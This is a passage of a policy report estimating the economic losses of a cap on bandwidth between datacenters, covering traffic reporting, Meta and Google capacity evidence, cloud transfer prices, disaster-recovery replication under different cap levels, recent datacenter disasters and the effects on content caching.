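- Tolerable delay. The operator should divide each service's traffic into bands, such as under a second, up to a minute, up to an hour, up to a day, and longer. It should also say what goes wrong when data arrives later than that.
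- Failures and drills. For every day on which a region or a major link failed, or on which the operator rehearsed a failure, it should report which traffic rose, by how much and for how long.

With ten services, 20 sites and 8,760 hours in a year, the main table would have about 33 million rows, which an ordinary database can handle. The larger operators already keep much of this data. Meta records demand by service, priority class, source region and destination region. When a ByteDance team asks for bandwidth, its request specifies the service, the two regions, the rate and a weight that reflects its importance. ESnet, a public research network with no competitors, publishes the yearly volume between its 20 busiest pairs of laboratories and research facilities, and can attribute some flows to projects such as the Large Hadron Collider. Commercial operators do have competitors, so a regulator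 would probably have to promise them confidentiality.

Where traffic is measured affects the totals. Meta's meters run on its servers. ByteDance found that meters of this kind missed traffic that entered its backbone from rented clouds or the public internet, because that traffic never passed through one of its own servers. In one region, the missed traffic made up about a third of incoming backbone traffic at the peak. ByteDance therefore moved the control point to switches at the entrances to the backbone, while software on the servers still labels outgoing traffic by service. A regulator could ask for both the total at the edge of each site and the breakdown from the servers, since a gap as large as a third would mean the breakdown omits a large share of the traffic.

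Tolerable delay will be the hardest item to measure reliably. Operators don't necessarily record it, and a provider that wants a looser cap has an incentive to describe its traffic as urgent. The best check is how the provider already treats the traffic. If it routinely holds a transfer until night, or lets other traffic go first for hours at a time, the regulator has good grounds to reject a claim that the same transfer can't wait a minute.

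## Turning lost bandwidth into an estimate of loss

Suppose a site sends an average of 1.5 terabits per second and the cap allows 1. Some of the site's traffic is worth far more than the rest, so simply multiplying the missing half terabit by a price per gigabyte can misstate the loss. *BwE* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google allocated bandwidth on the links between its sites at the time. A service's first 10 gigabits per second might have the highest priority on the network, and anything beyond that a much lower one. In one example, a user's traffic has a weight of 10 up to 1 gigabit per second, 1 up to 2 gigabits, and 0.1 after that. These weights aren't prices, but they suggest that the last tenth of a site's traffic is worth much less than a tenth of the total, as long as the operator can choose what to drop.

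Evidence on the value of bandwidth comes from tests in which an operator withholds it from a working service, from networks that have run short, and from the prices customers pay.

### Withholding bandwidth from a working service

Meta tests its internal bandwidth limits on live traffic every few months. Ahuja and colleagues report a September 2021 test on Coldstorage, the company's long-term archive and one of its biggest services. Engineers cut the service's guaranteed outgoing rate in one region to 1 terabit per second, which equals the middle reference cap but applied to one service rather than a whole site. They first let traffic above that rate through, then had the network switches drop 12.5 percent of it, then 50 percent, then all of it, moving up a step about every 35 minutes. The test involved roughly 10,000 servers, and Meta's other services ran as usual. Ahuja and colleagues say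 the test lasted 105 minutes, but the times they quote for their charts imply a longer run.

At every stage, traffic within the guaranteed terabit got through with almost no loss. Reads from another region hardly slowed while the switches were dropping less than half of the excess traffic. They slowed more as losses rose, but recovered sharply when the switches dropped all of it, because the affected servers then accepted no connections and the others handled the requests.

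Writes suffered badly even when the loss was small, and some failed outright. A write ties two machines together for a while, and moving the work to another server takes time. The engineers had limited only the traffic leaving the region, while writes mostly bring data in, so a cap on one direction can harm traffic in the other. This probably happened because the dropped data included the storage servers' replies.

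The reads held up partly because of how Meta chose what to drop. Its software picks a fraction of the servers and marks all of the service's traffic from them as excess. This helps because many applications can cope with a failed server but not with scattered failures of individual connections. Google fared worse when it lost capacity on part of its network. Kumar and colleagues report that losses were very high in several priority classes and stayed high until engineers turned on limits at the sending servers. The damage from a cap would therefore depend on the provider's software as well as on the size of the cap.

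A test of about two hours understates the harm from a permanent cap because it ends before a backlog matters. Suppose users request 1.5 terabits per second of reads from Coldstorage and the cap allows 1. After 105 minutes the backlog is about 390 terabytes, and once the test is over, a spare terabit per second clears it in under an hour. Under a permanent cap the backlog grows by 5.4 petabytes a day. If the service handles requests in order, a new request waits half a day by the end of the first day and a full day by the end of the second. Coldstorage promises a wait of less than 24 hours, so it would break that promise from the third day. The wait would then keep growing until users requested less data.

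The test also did not restrict the rest of Meta's network. If every site had a cap, there would be fewer places to send the displaced work. On the other hand, the sudden losses probably made writes look more fragile than they would be under a planned cap, because a provider with time to prepare could slow writes down before they failed.

A regulator who wanted better evidence could ask a provider to run a test for longer than the longest delay the service's users accept, which for Coldstorage means several days. The provider would need to limit several regions at once and report what happened to users as well as how much data was lost.

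### A shortage that lasted years

Meta has also run short of bandwidth unintentionally. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2022 that demand was growing roughly 30 percent faster than the company could add capacity, because fiber was increasingly scarce. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened on Meta's backbone as AI traffic added to the demand.

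Most of the visible harm fell on bulk transfers, which include data for offline AI training and archives. Meta's target for this class is that packet loss between two regions stays at or below 0.1 percent in at least 99 percent of minutes. That permits higher loss for about 14 minutes a day, but Meta didn't meet the target consistently until 2024. The shortage also affected important work. One service that supplies data for training language models had less and less spare bandwidth during 2024.

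For urgent traffic, much of the harm was increased risk. Between June 2021 and July 2022, Meta saw a tenfold rise in situations where the next major failure could have disrupted its two highest classes of traffic. Maintenance also became hard to schedule because taking equipment out of service could cause congestion, and this delayed upgrades that would have added capacity. Counting only lost or late data would miss both the increased risk and the maintenance problems.

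Meta recovered a good deal of bandwidth by using its fiber better. Its backbone consists of eight parallel networks, and its old software split traffic equally among them. In an example from Iqbal and colleagues, seven of the networks can each carry 5 terabits per second and the eighth only 3, for a total capacity of 38. With equal shares, the eighth network limits the total to 24, and switching it off would raise that to 35. The new software gives each network a share that matches its capacity. In simulations it cut the shortfall for bulk traffic by 75 percent, and after Meta introduced it in January 2024, the company consistently met its target for bulk traffic.

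Meta also made its backbone recover faster from broken links. Traffic used to take up to 18 seconds to recover from a complete link failure and 15 to 90 seconds to recover from a partial one. It now takes at most 3 to 5 seconds in both cases.

Late in 2024, engineers took a quarter of a major hub's capacity out of service for a long upgrade. Bulk traffic suffered little because traffic was moved onto fiber with spare capacity, so the upgrade doesn't show that a provider could lose a quarter of its bandwidth at almost no cost. Better routing would also help under a cap on installed capacity, but not under a cap on measured traffic, which limits how much a site may send by any route.

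Some of the harm from Meta's shortage wouldn't occur under a traffic cap either, because a provider that had to cut its traffic would have plenty of spare fiber, which would make maintenance easier. But Meta was able to keep adding capacity throughout the shortage, while a capped provider would fall further behind as demand grew. The most useful lesson is probably how slowly Meta recovered. Its new routing arrived eighteen months after the end of the period in which risks rose tenfold, even though Meta controlled the whole network and had strong reasons to hurry.

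### What transfers between regions sell for

One terabit per second moves about 3.9 exabytes (3.9 billion gigabytes) a year, so each cent per gigabyte is worth about $39 million a year. The table applies this to the list prices in Microsoft Azure's *Bandwidth pricing*.

| Transfer between regions | Price per gigabyte | Value of 1 terabit per second for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Within North America or within Europe | 2 cents | $79 million |
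| From North America or Europe to another continent | 5 cents | $197 million |
| Within Asia, within Oceania, or within the Middle East and Africa | 8 cents | $315 million |
| Within or from South America | 16 cents | $631 million |

The other two large providers charge about the same on the main routes. AWS's *Amazon S3* uses a price of 2 cents per gigabyte in a worked example of a transfer from Oregon to Northern Virginia. Google Cloud's *All networking pricing* lists 2 cents within North America or Europe, 5 cents between them, and 14 cents to or from South America. Google bills by the gibibyte, which is 7 percent larger than a gigabyte, so its prices per gigabyte are slightly lower than those listed.

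Few customers who send this much data are likely to pay list price. According to *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, AWS asks customers who transfer more than 500 terabytes a month to contact it, and a link running at 1 terabit per second transfers that much in 67 minutes. AWS also invites customers in the EU to request lower rates for some uses under the European Data Act. Microsoft Azure says its published prices are estimates and that actual prices depend on the customer's agreement.

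Even the price a customer actually pays can overstate the cost to the provider. That price includes profit, and a late transfer usually earns the same fee as one that arrives on time. A customer who can't copy data to another region may spend part of the money on storage or servers in its current region, often with the same provider.

A provider could gain from a cap by charging more for the bandwidth that remains. Suppose customers want 1.5 terabits per second at 2 cents per gigabyte, and the price would have to rise to 4 cents to reduce demand to the cap of 1 terabit per second. The provider's yearly revenue would rise from $118 million to $158 million. Its customers would be about $99 million worse off, if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Multiplying the missing half terabit per second by the old price gives $39 million, which is neither the provider's loss nor the customers'.

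Some traffic can't be valued by its price. AWS doesn't charge for the copies that its DocumentDB database keeps in several zones of one region, so an estimate based on price would value them at nothing, even if a cap restricted them. The data that Google or Meta moves for its own services has no market price either.

A data transfer is worth at least its price to the customer, but the customer's loss without it can be far higher. In the AWS example, a company copies about 5 gigabytes of new table data from Oregon to Virginia each day, and the transfer costs $2.95 a month. If a disaster destroyed the data in Oregon and there was no copy in Virginia, the company would lose much more than that.

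Prices also give some evidence on the cost of delay. AWS sells an option that guarantees how soon a file reaches the other region. An older answer on AWS's question forum, *cost of moving objects between buckets in s3 with the api*, puts the extra charge at 1.5 cents per gigabyte. Customers who buy the option presumably expect delay to cost them at least that much. Those who know about it and don't buy it either expect delay to cost them less or find the ordinary service fast enough. A provider could tell a regulator what share of its traffic uses the option, which would be more reliable evidence than a survey because these customers are spending their own money.

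### Managing with less bandwidth

An analyst using any of these methods will get the wrong answer without considering how people would adapt. Meta's network team often can't promise all the bandwidth that a service's managers request. According to Ahuja and colleagues, the managers may then look for another traffic pattern, for instance by using different regions, or go ahead without a guarantee, as many do. Others may have to move servers, which can change the needs of other services that depend on theirs.

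- **Scheduling.** An operator can move flexible transfers to quiet hours. Google ran many of its long-distance links at 90 percent of capacity by filling the gaps with low-priority file transfers that tolerate some loss. A provider that managed the same under a 1-terabit cap could send an average of 0.9 terabits per second. Without flexible traffic it would have to stay well below that to leave room for peaks. Scheduling does nothing for a site whose average demand is above the cap.
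- **Compression and sending less.** If data shrinks by half, a 1-terabit link carries 2 terabits' worth. Video usually travels in compressed form already, and encrypted data hardly shrinks at all, so the customer would have to compress it before encrypting it. AWS also advises customers to redesign database queries so that they return less data.
- **Local copies and hardware.** A cache or a database replica near the users can answer requests that would otherwise cross between regions. One Meta service did the opposite and began to fetch content from datacenters that it had previously taken from caches near users. Traffic from one region rose to 10 percent above the forecast peak, and other services lost data. Local copies cost money for storage and servers, and someone still has to keep them up to date.
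- **Shipped disks.** Ten petabytes fit on 500 disks of 20 terabytes each. Sending that much at 25 gigabits per second would take 37 days, so disks would win easily even if loading, transport and unloading took a week. At 1 terabit per second the link needs only 22 hours. Shipping therefore makes sense mainly under the lowest reference cap, and only for data that can wait.

The cost of adapting limits the loss. If a customer can avoid sending a gigabyte by spending 3 cents on local storage, being unable to send it costs that customer at most 3 cents. Very high losses per gigabyte are plausible only where there is no workaround, or where nobody has had time to build one.

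### The formula

For one site over one year:

**Loss = value of traffic stopped + cost of delay + cost of workarounds + cost of idle fiber**

The value of traffic stopped is the number of gigabytes never sent, multiplied by what the customer and provider together lose on each. The cost of delay is the number of gigabytes that arrive late, multiplied by a cost that depends on how late they are. Workarounds include compression, scheduling software, extra local hardware and shipped disks. Idle fiber is the yearly cost of links that the provider has built but can't use because of the cap, minus anything it can earn by leasing them out.

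The total would be too high if it counted the same gigabyte twice, for example as stopped traffic and again as data that went by truck. It would also be too high if it counted the fiber twice. Part of the price of a transfer pays for the links, so valuing stopped traffic at its full price already includes their cost. The last term therefore belongs in the formula only if the first term leaves out the part of the price that pays for the network.

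The analyst should estimate the loss separately for each use. Storage services make this harder because they move data for many other services. Google handled the same problem by attributing a shared service's bandwidth to the user whose request caused the transfer, and traffic reports to a regulator could follow the same rule.

The table shows costs for the site from the start of this section, which sends 1.5 terabits per second and faces a cap of 1 terabit per second. The cap applies to average traffic over an hour, so some data also has to wait until night. The costs are all assumed for illustration.

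| Part of the loss | Traffic affected (terabits per second) | Assumed cost per gigabyte | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.3 | 0.5 cents | $5.9 million |
| Extra storage and servers near users | 0.1 | 3 cents | $11.8 million |
| Traffic that nobody sends | 0.1 | 5 cents | $19.7 million |
| Traffic that waits until night | 0.2 | 0.5 cents | $3.9 million |
| Idle fiber | not applicable | not applicable | $10 million |
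| Total | | | $51 million |

The result depends mostly on the value of the traffic that would no longer be sent. If each of those gigabytes were worth a dollar instead of 5 cents, the total would be $426 million under the same cap and with the same traffic. An analyst with limited time should therefore find out which traffic would stop before refining the cost of compression.

The table also assumes that the workarounds are ready. If the cap took effect before the provider had installed any compression or local hardware, the provider would have to stop sending the whole half terabit. At 5 cents per gigabyte, and with the same costs for delay and idle fiber, it would lose about $112 million in the first year. Meta's experience suggests that lawmakers would need to give providers at least 18 months' notice to avoid most of the additional loss.

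## Estimating the loss in disaster recovery and data replication

A bank keeps a distant copy of its records in case a fire or other disaster destroys the originals. To estimate the loss from a bandwidth cap, an analyst has to work out how old or incomplete the cap would leave such copies, and then what that would cost in a disaster.

### How each kind of replication responds to a cap

A synchronous write takes four steps:

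1. An application sends a change, such as a payment, to the main database.
2. The main database stores the change and sends it to the second site.
3. The second site stores it too and sends back a confirmation.
4. The main database tells the application that the payment has gone through.

With synchronous copying, no confirmed payment is lost if the main site burns down, but every change has to wait for a round trip between sites. That takes at least 1 millisecond at 100 kilometers, and at least 11 milliseconds between Frankfurt and Dublin, which are about 1,100 kilometers apart. At that distance, a system that must finish one update to an account balance before starting the next could make at most about 90 updates a second to that account. Synchronous copying therefore mostly stays within a region, and a cap would hardly affect it unless the law counted each zone as a site.

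Where a cap applies, it slows database writes. Suppose a database's share of the link is 10 gigabits per second and a burst produces 5 gigabytes of changes. The link needs four seconds to carry them, so the last customer in the burst waits four seconds for a confirmation that normally takes a few milliseconds. If demand would keep producing 12 gigabits of changes per second, the application has to slow to the speed of the link and loses a sixth of its transactions. The operator can instead let the database continue without waiting for the other datacenter to confirm each write, but then a disaster can destroy the records of recent payments.

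With asynchronous replication, the main site confirms a payment as soon as it has stored it. It then queues the change and sends it over the link to the second site, which applies changes in order as they arrive. A cap makes the queue longer, but customers notice nothing unless the main site fails, in which case everything still in the queue is lost. The recovery point is the age of the oldest change that has not reached the second site.

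A cap can also prevent a customer from ever having a distant copy of their data. To create one, the link has to carry all the existing data as well as new changes. If the changes alone use up the customer's share of the bandwidth, the first full copy never finishes. A provider short of bandwidth might also stop offering distant copies to new customers, or charge so much that some go without.

### How much bandwidth the copies need

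For replication that sends every change, the link has to satisfy

**bandwidth ≥ rate of change × number of distant copies**

on average over time. Suppose the data at a site changes at 0.6 terabits per second and the provider keeps two distant copies. The copies need 1.2 terabits per second, and a 1-terabit cap leaves a shortfall of 0.2. The backlog grows by about 2.2 petabytes a day without limit. After 30 days the copies are five days out of date, and after 60 days they are ten days out of date.

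A copy can fall behind even when a site's average traffic is below the cap. Suppose a site needs 1.5 terabits per second for eight busy hours and 0.5 for the other sixteen, an average of 0.83. Under a cap of 1 terabit per second measured hour by hour, the queue reaches 1.8 petabytes by the end of the busy period, and the newest change in it waits four hours to be sent. If the cap averages traffic over a day, the same site has no delay.

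The number of copies matters as much as the rate of change. *Inter-Datacenter Bulk Transfers*, a research survey by Luo, Yu and colleagues, reports that transfers to several destinations, such as those of search indexes and video libraries, make up as much as 91 percent of the load at some large online services. The figure dates from around 2019. Such services keep many copies partly for speed, so a bank's backups probably have fewer destinations.

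Providers can reduce the load on the original site by having a site that receives a copy forward it to others. As Nawrot and Morton explain, Google's copying service can send one copy of a file from the United States to Europe and use it as the source for other European copies. This helps when the cap limits each site's total. With four distant copies and data changing at 0.3 terabits per second, a site that sends every copy itself needs 1.2 terabits per second, which exceeds the middle cap. If it sends one copy and the receiving site sends the other three, the busiest site is the receiving one, at 0.9 terabits per second. The receiving site must have that much of its own allowance to spare.

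Providers can also send less data by copying less often. If someone edits a file twenty times in a day, a nightly backup sends only the last version. The backlog can't grow forever, because at worst the provider sends the entire collection over and over. But the customer must accept a recovery point of a day, and at the lowest cap a full pass over a large collection can take months.

Links also need spare capacity to catch up after interruptions. If copying normally uses half of the allowance, a one-day interruption takes a day to make up. If copying uses 90 percent, only a tenth is left for the backlog, and the same interruption takes nine days.

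### How long it takes to rebuild a site

The time to restore data over a link is the amount of data divided by the bandwidth. One hundred petabytes is 800 million gigabits, which would take 32 million seconds, or about a year, to restore at 25 gigabits per second. The table also shows how much of the 100 petabytes could change each day before the distant copies fell behind.

| Reference cap | Time to rebuild 100 petabytes | Most that can change daily, one distant copy | Most that can change daily, three distant copies |
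|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 370 days | 0.27% | 0.09% |
| 1 terabit per second | 9.3 days | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| 10 terabits per second | 22 hours | all of it | 36% |

These figures are for a site that uses its entire allowance for rebuilding or replication. If half goes to other traffic, the rebuild takes twice as long and the site can replicate only half as much changed data.

Spreading the data over several new sites would speed up the rebuild. At the lowest cap, ten sites that each received a tenth of the data from a different source would finish in 37 days. Having backups in several places doesn't speed up the rebuild of a single new site, because the cap also limits what that site may receive. Shipping the data on 5,000 disks of 20 terabytes each, if it took a week or two, would be far faster than sending it under the lowest cap and about as fast as sending it under the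 middle one.

A customer with a working standby elsewhere can switch to it within minutes or hours, because it already holds the data. But the customer has no spare while the lost site is being rebuilt, so a second disaster in that time could destroy the only remaining copy. A cap of 25 gigabits per second would extend the period without a spare from days to a year. Customers who have only a backup, with no servers ready to use it, are much worse off because their service stays down until enough of the data has arrived.

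### What three recent disasters show about bandwidth

The three disasters below are better evidence for the value of keeping a distant copy of data than for the value of copying it quickly, since a slow link caused none of them.

On September 26, 2025, a fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, the South Korean government's main datacenter, destroyed 96 systems, and officials shut down another 551 to protect them from heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Lee (2025) reported in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* that the fire also disrupted the postal service and emergency calls. The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, where officials kept their work files. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* puts the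 loss at 858 terabytes and the number of users at 125,000. Lee gives a figure of 750,000 officials, which may count everyone entitled to an account.

G-Drive had no backup. A ministry official explained that the government had not backed it up like its other systems because it was high-capacity, low-performance storage. The link can't have been the obstacle, since a full copy of 858 terabytes takes a little over three days even at 25 gigabits per second. At the cloud list price of 2 cents per gigabyte, sending the copy to another region would cost about $17,000, plus the storage. Using that transfer price to estimate the loss would value the work files of 125,000 people at about 14 cents per person.

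A backup alone doesn't restore a service quickly. All of the 96 destroyed systems except G-Drive had some backup, according to BEST Magazine, but Asia Business Daily found that none had a standby server ready to take over. Six days after the fire, the government had restored only 110 of the 647 systems, and workers were still cleaning dust off equipment. Dividing the amount of data by the bandwidth therefore gives the minimum recovery time, and the actual time can be much longer.

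More bandwidth would not have prevented any part of the outage at Amazon's Northern Virginia region on October 19 and 20, 2025, which started with a software fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other services rely on. New connections to it failed for more than two and a half hours, and related problems lasted until the next afternoon. Customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could keep using them, although updates to and from Virginia fell behind. AWS's own support site switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because of bad account data.

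The recovery is still relevant to how a cap should measure traffic. AWS restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., and the copies had fully caught up by 2:32, receiving 157 minutes of delayed updates in seven minutes. If customers had been writing at the usual rate and no copy had started catching up earlier, the links would have carried about 23 times the normal replication traffic for those seven minutes. The true peak was probably lower, since many applications had stopped working. Under a cap that held this traffic to twice its normal rate, catching up would have taken another 157 minutes, and a disaster in that time could have destroyed the updates still waiting.

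The most relevant of the three cases is the damage to Amazon's datacenters in the Persian Gulf. In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. In September, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The data was lost because several zones were physically damaged at once, which copies within a region cannot survive.

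A low cap could have made the loss worse. AWS's public incident log, *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), shows that the company began advising customers in Bahrain on March 2 to copy data out of the region. The region became unavailable only after a second zone failed in April. Most customers moved in time. They had at least 30 days, although Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) shows that service failed again in late March. If the cap had treated the region as one site, customers together could have moved out at most:

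- 8.1 petabytes in 30 days at 25 gigabits per second;
- 324 petabytes at 1 terabit per second;
- 3.2 exabytes at 10 terabits per second.

AWS doesn't publish how much data the region held. A cloud region could easily hold more than 8 petabytes, so the lowest cap would probably have left many customers with data they could see but couldn't move in time. Customers in the UAE had less warning, with about 18 hours between the first zone's failure and the second's, during which the region's main storage service still worked normally. At 25 gigabits per second, they could have moved about 200 terabytes in that time, less than a quarter of the data in South Korea's lost G-Drive. At 1 terabit per second, they could have moved 8 petabytes.

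Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, restored its service overnight by moving to other AWS regions, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. A move like this needs high bandwidth for one night and little before or after.

Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, expects the attacks to push many customers from using one region to using several. Replication traffic would then grow even if the amount of data stayed the same, so an estimate based on traffic from before March 2026 would be too low.

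### Legal duties to keep distant copies

Some customers cannot legally accept an older copy or a longer outage. The strictest limits apply to financial markets. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025, requires banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial companies to back up their data and to set recovery times and recovery points according to how critical each function is. It sets no single recovery limit for ordinary banks. Central securities depositories, which keep the official records of who owns shares and bonds, must have a second site far enough away that one event won't hit both. The detailed rules under the act give clearing houses two hours to recover critical functions. Exchanges must be able to resume trading within or close to two hours and lose almost no data.

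A similar US rule, Regulation SCI, requires exchanges and clearing agencies to have geographically diverse backup systems designed to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and trading by the next business day.

Hospitals and governments face looser requirements. US health privacy rules (HIPAA) require hospitals to keep retrievable, exact copies of electronic patient records and to have a plan for restoring them, but set no minimum distance for the copies and no deadline for the restoration. In January 2025 the US health department proposed a 72-hour deadline for restoring certain systems. US federal agencies must store backups of their more important systems at a separate site that doesn't face the same threats. The EU's data protection law requires organizations to be able to restore personal data "in a timely manner", which is open to interpretation.

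The next table shows whether these deadlines can be met under the reference caps. It assumes that a site uses its full allowance to receive backups and that each hospital has 500 terabytes to restore.

| Reference cap | Data restored in 2 hours | Data restored in 72 hours | Hospitals restored in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 22.5 terabytes | 810 terabytes | 1 |
| 1 terabit per second | 900 terabytes | 32 petabytes | 64 |
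| 10 terabits per second | 9 petabytes | 324 petabytes | 648 |

Even without a cap, a large clearing house can't rely on fetching a backup to recover within two hours, because it also has to start the systems and check the data. It needs a standby that already holds all its data, so the cap would affect only the stream of changes sent to the standby, which can be small. An exchange that records 100,000 events a second at 2 kilobytes each produces 1.6 gigabits per second. Fifteen such exchanges would fit under even the lowest cap if the provider carried nothing else. The two-hour rules therefore look achievable at all three cap levels, provided that the provider sends the exchanges' changes before other traffic.

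Keeping data loss near zero is harder when the copy is far away. An exchange can keep a synchronous copy nearby and an asynchronous one far away, so that it loses no data in a fire and only the last few seconds of data in a regional disaster. A cap on bandwidth between regions would affect only the distant copy. If the provider sent video and nightly backups ahead of the exchange's changes, the exchange could lose hours of data instead of seconds.

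Hospitals have more trouble under a low cap because they often store large images and are less likely to pay for a full standby. A regional disaster would also affect many of them at once. At 25 gigabits per second, a site could restore the data of one of these hospitals in 44 hours, but restoring two would take 89 hours and miss a 72-hour deadline.

None of these rules gives the bank or hospital a right to bandwidth. Under DORA, a bank that hires a cloud provider must still meet its own obligations, but if each site were capped, the bank would share the provider's allowance with every other customer at that site. It would need a contract guaranteeing it a share, which the provider could charge for. The price of such guarantees would be useful evidence of what protection is worth.

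Some countries instead require data to stay within their borders. Christian describes customers in the Gulf, including banks, hospitals and local agencies, who couldn't legally move their data to a working region abroad. A cap on international links would change nothing for them, because they are already forbidden to keep a copy abroad. If their country has only one region, they have no protection against losing it, with or without a cap.

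### Putting a price on lost protection

For a customer whose copies would be older, or whose recovery would be slower, the extra loss in an average year is

**chance of a disaster × (extra hours of data lost × cost per hour + extra hours of downtime × cost per hour)**

Suppose a bank has a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing the cloud region it runs in. With a cap, it would lose the last four hours of records instead of about the last minute, and it would take twelve hours to restore service instead of two. If each hour of lost records costs $2 million to reconstruct and each hour of downtime costs $1 million, the cap adds $18 million to the cost of a disaster, or an average of $90,000 a year. All of these figures are assumed.

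If a workaround would avoid the delay for less than $90,000 a year, the analyst should count the workaround's cost instead. In the full loss formula, the $90,000 belongs under the cost of delay if the copy arrives late, or under the value of traffic stopped if it never arrives.

If 1,000 such banks and companies use the same region, an average loss of $90,000 each adds up to $90 million a year, but they would lose $18 billion at once about every 200 years. Insurers and financial regulators would treat that very differently from a steady cost, so an estimate should report both figures.

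The chance of a disaster is the least certain number in the calculation. Fires and software faults are common enough for providers to have records of them, but there are no useful records of damage to two regions in two countries within a day. The analyst should at least show the results for a chance of 1 in 1,000 and a chance of 1 in 50. For the bank, these are $18,000 and $360,000.

The loss from a delay also rarely grows in proportion to its length. Luo and colleagues distinguish hard deadlines, after which a transfer is useless, from soft ones, after which its value declines gradually. A nightly backup has a soft deadline, because a copy that finishes at noon is still worth having. Moving data out of a region under attack has a hard deadline, but nobody knows in advance when it will fall.

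### Who would lose protection under each cap

The following judgments assume a cloud site that stores 100 petabytes, of which 2 percent changes each day, and keeps one distant copy. Keeping that copy up to date takes about 185 gigabits per second. The judgments also assume that the cap does not apply to copying within 100 kilometers and that the provider sends the most critical changes first.

| Reference cap | Lose nothing | Must pay for workarounds | Lose protection |
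|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | Customers who need only nearby copies; exchanges and others with small, critical databases | Customers who can accept a copy a week or more old, on shipped disks | Customers with large collections that change daily; anyone who must leave a failing region quickly; most hospitals without a standby |
| 1 terabit per second | Most customers with a single distant copy or a working standby | Providers, for scheduling and priority systems; customers with several distant copies | Customers with petabytes in backup and no standby; some of those leaving a failing region |
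| 10 terabits per second | Nearly all customers | Providers at very large or unusually busy sites | Customers at the largest sites, if an entire region has to move within a day or two |

At the lowest cap, only about 14 percent of the daily changes would fit. The provider would have to put the rest on roughly 90 disks a day or leave it without a distant copy. Small customers might hardly notice, because 25 gigabits per second is enough for 54,000 companies that each copy 5 gigabytes a day. The harm would fall on the minority of customers who hold most of the data.

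The effect of the middle cap, 1 terabit per second, is much harder to judge because replication would share that bandwidth with all other traffic. The average Meta datacenter sends about 4 terabits per second, and a cloud site with that much traffic would have to cut other uses heavily to leave room for 185 gigabits per second of replication. It probably would, since replication is among the last things its customers would give up. Disaster recovery would then continue fairly well under the cap, and the losses would fall on lower-priority traffic.

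The judgment for the middle cap depends heavily on the share of data that changes each day. If 10 percent of the site's data changed daily, one distant copy would need 926 gigabits per second, almost the whole allowance, leaving too little for a second copy. Providers don't publish this share, but they could calculate it from their replication and backup records, and a regulator should ask for it before setting a cap near 1 terabit per second.

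## Estimating the loss in content distribution and storage tiering

Suppose a software company has to send an urgent 500-megabyte patch to 100 million devices. If every device fetched it from one datacenter, that datacenter would have to send 50 petabytes, which would take half a year at 25 gigabits per second. If the company first puts one copy in each of 1,000 caches near users, the datacenter has to send only half a terabyte, which takes less than three minutes. The devices then download the patch from the caches.

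A cap on bandwidth between datacenters mainly affects filling caches. Serving users moves far more data, but usually from the cache to homes and phones over an internet provider's network. Like cache filling, storage tiering moves large files that can often wait, so the loss from a cap depends mostly on how long each file can wait and how many copies must cross the capped links.

### How much data the caches take in

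Netflix gives internet providers free servers that store part of its catalog. It updates each one during a 12-hour window, normally from 2 a.m. to 2 p.m. local time. The larger of its two models downloads at most 1.2 gigabits per second, or about 6.5 terabytes per window. According to Netflix's *Open Connect Appliances*, this model can send viewers about 200 gigabits per second, 167 times its maximum download rate. The smaller model downloads up to 0.4 gigabits per second and sends out about 80.

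The next table shows how many of the larger servers one datacenter could fill directly if it used its whole allowance for them and they all had the same window.

| Reference cap | Servers filled at the maximum rate | Video those servers can send to viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 20 | 4 terabits per second |
| 1 terabit per second | 833 | 167 terabits per second |
| 10 terabits per second | 8,333 | 1,667 terabits per second |

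The datacenter could supply many more servers than this, because Netflix's servers also fill from one another. Once one server in a cluster has downloaded a film, the others try to copy it from that server. For comparison, Netflix's viewers together received "tens of terabits per second" at peak around 2016, according to Netflix.

Most cache filling can wait until it is night at the cache's location. Netflix (2021) told the International Telecommunication Union that internet providers prefer it not to fill caches at peak hours, when filling costs the providers most. When it is 2 a.m. in Tokyo, it is 9 or 10 a.m. in California, so a datacenter that supplies the whole world sends updates around the clock. This schedule suits a cap with a short averaging window but leaves less room to shift traffic to other hours.

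Delaying a file by a few hours costs little, but failing to deliver it at all can cost a lot per gigabyte. Netflix (2017) said it could copy a new show into a region once and then stream it thousands or millions of times. Suppose an hour of film is 3 gigabytes and 10,000 people watch it from one cache, each paying the equivalent of 10 cents. That is $1,000 of viewing, or about $333 per gigabyte, compared with a list price of 2 cents for the transfer. The real loss would be smaller because many viewers would watch something else.

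The wording of the cap could change these estimates. If the law counts all traffic leaving a covered site, it would count video sent to viewers. One of Netflix's larger servers running at full speed would send data at eight times the lowest cap. Lawmakers would have to exempt either traffic to users or cache locations, and in both cases they would need a way to stop developers from sending model updates by the same route.

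### Files that a cache doesn't have

Netflix can fill its caches in advance because its catalog is finite and its viewing patterns are predictable. This is harder for a service whose users upload their own videos. When someone requests a file that the cache lacks, the cache has to fetch it immediately, often at the busiest time of day. A cache's hit rate is the share of requests it can serve from its own storage.

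Few cache hit rates are public. Netflix's *Open Connect Deployment Guide* says one server can handle about 70 to 90 percent of requests, but the guide dates from when a server delivered only 8 gigabits per second. Some of the remaining requests presumably go to other Netflix caches and never cross a link between datacenters.

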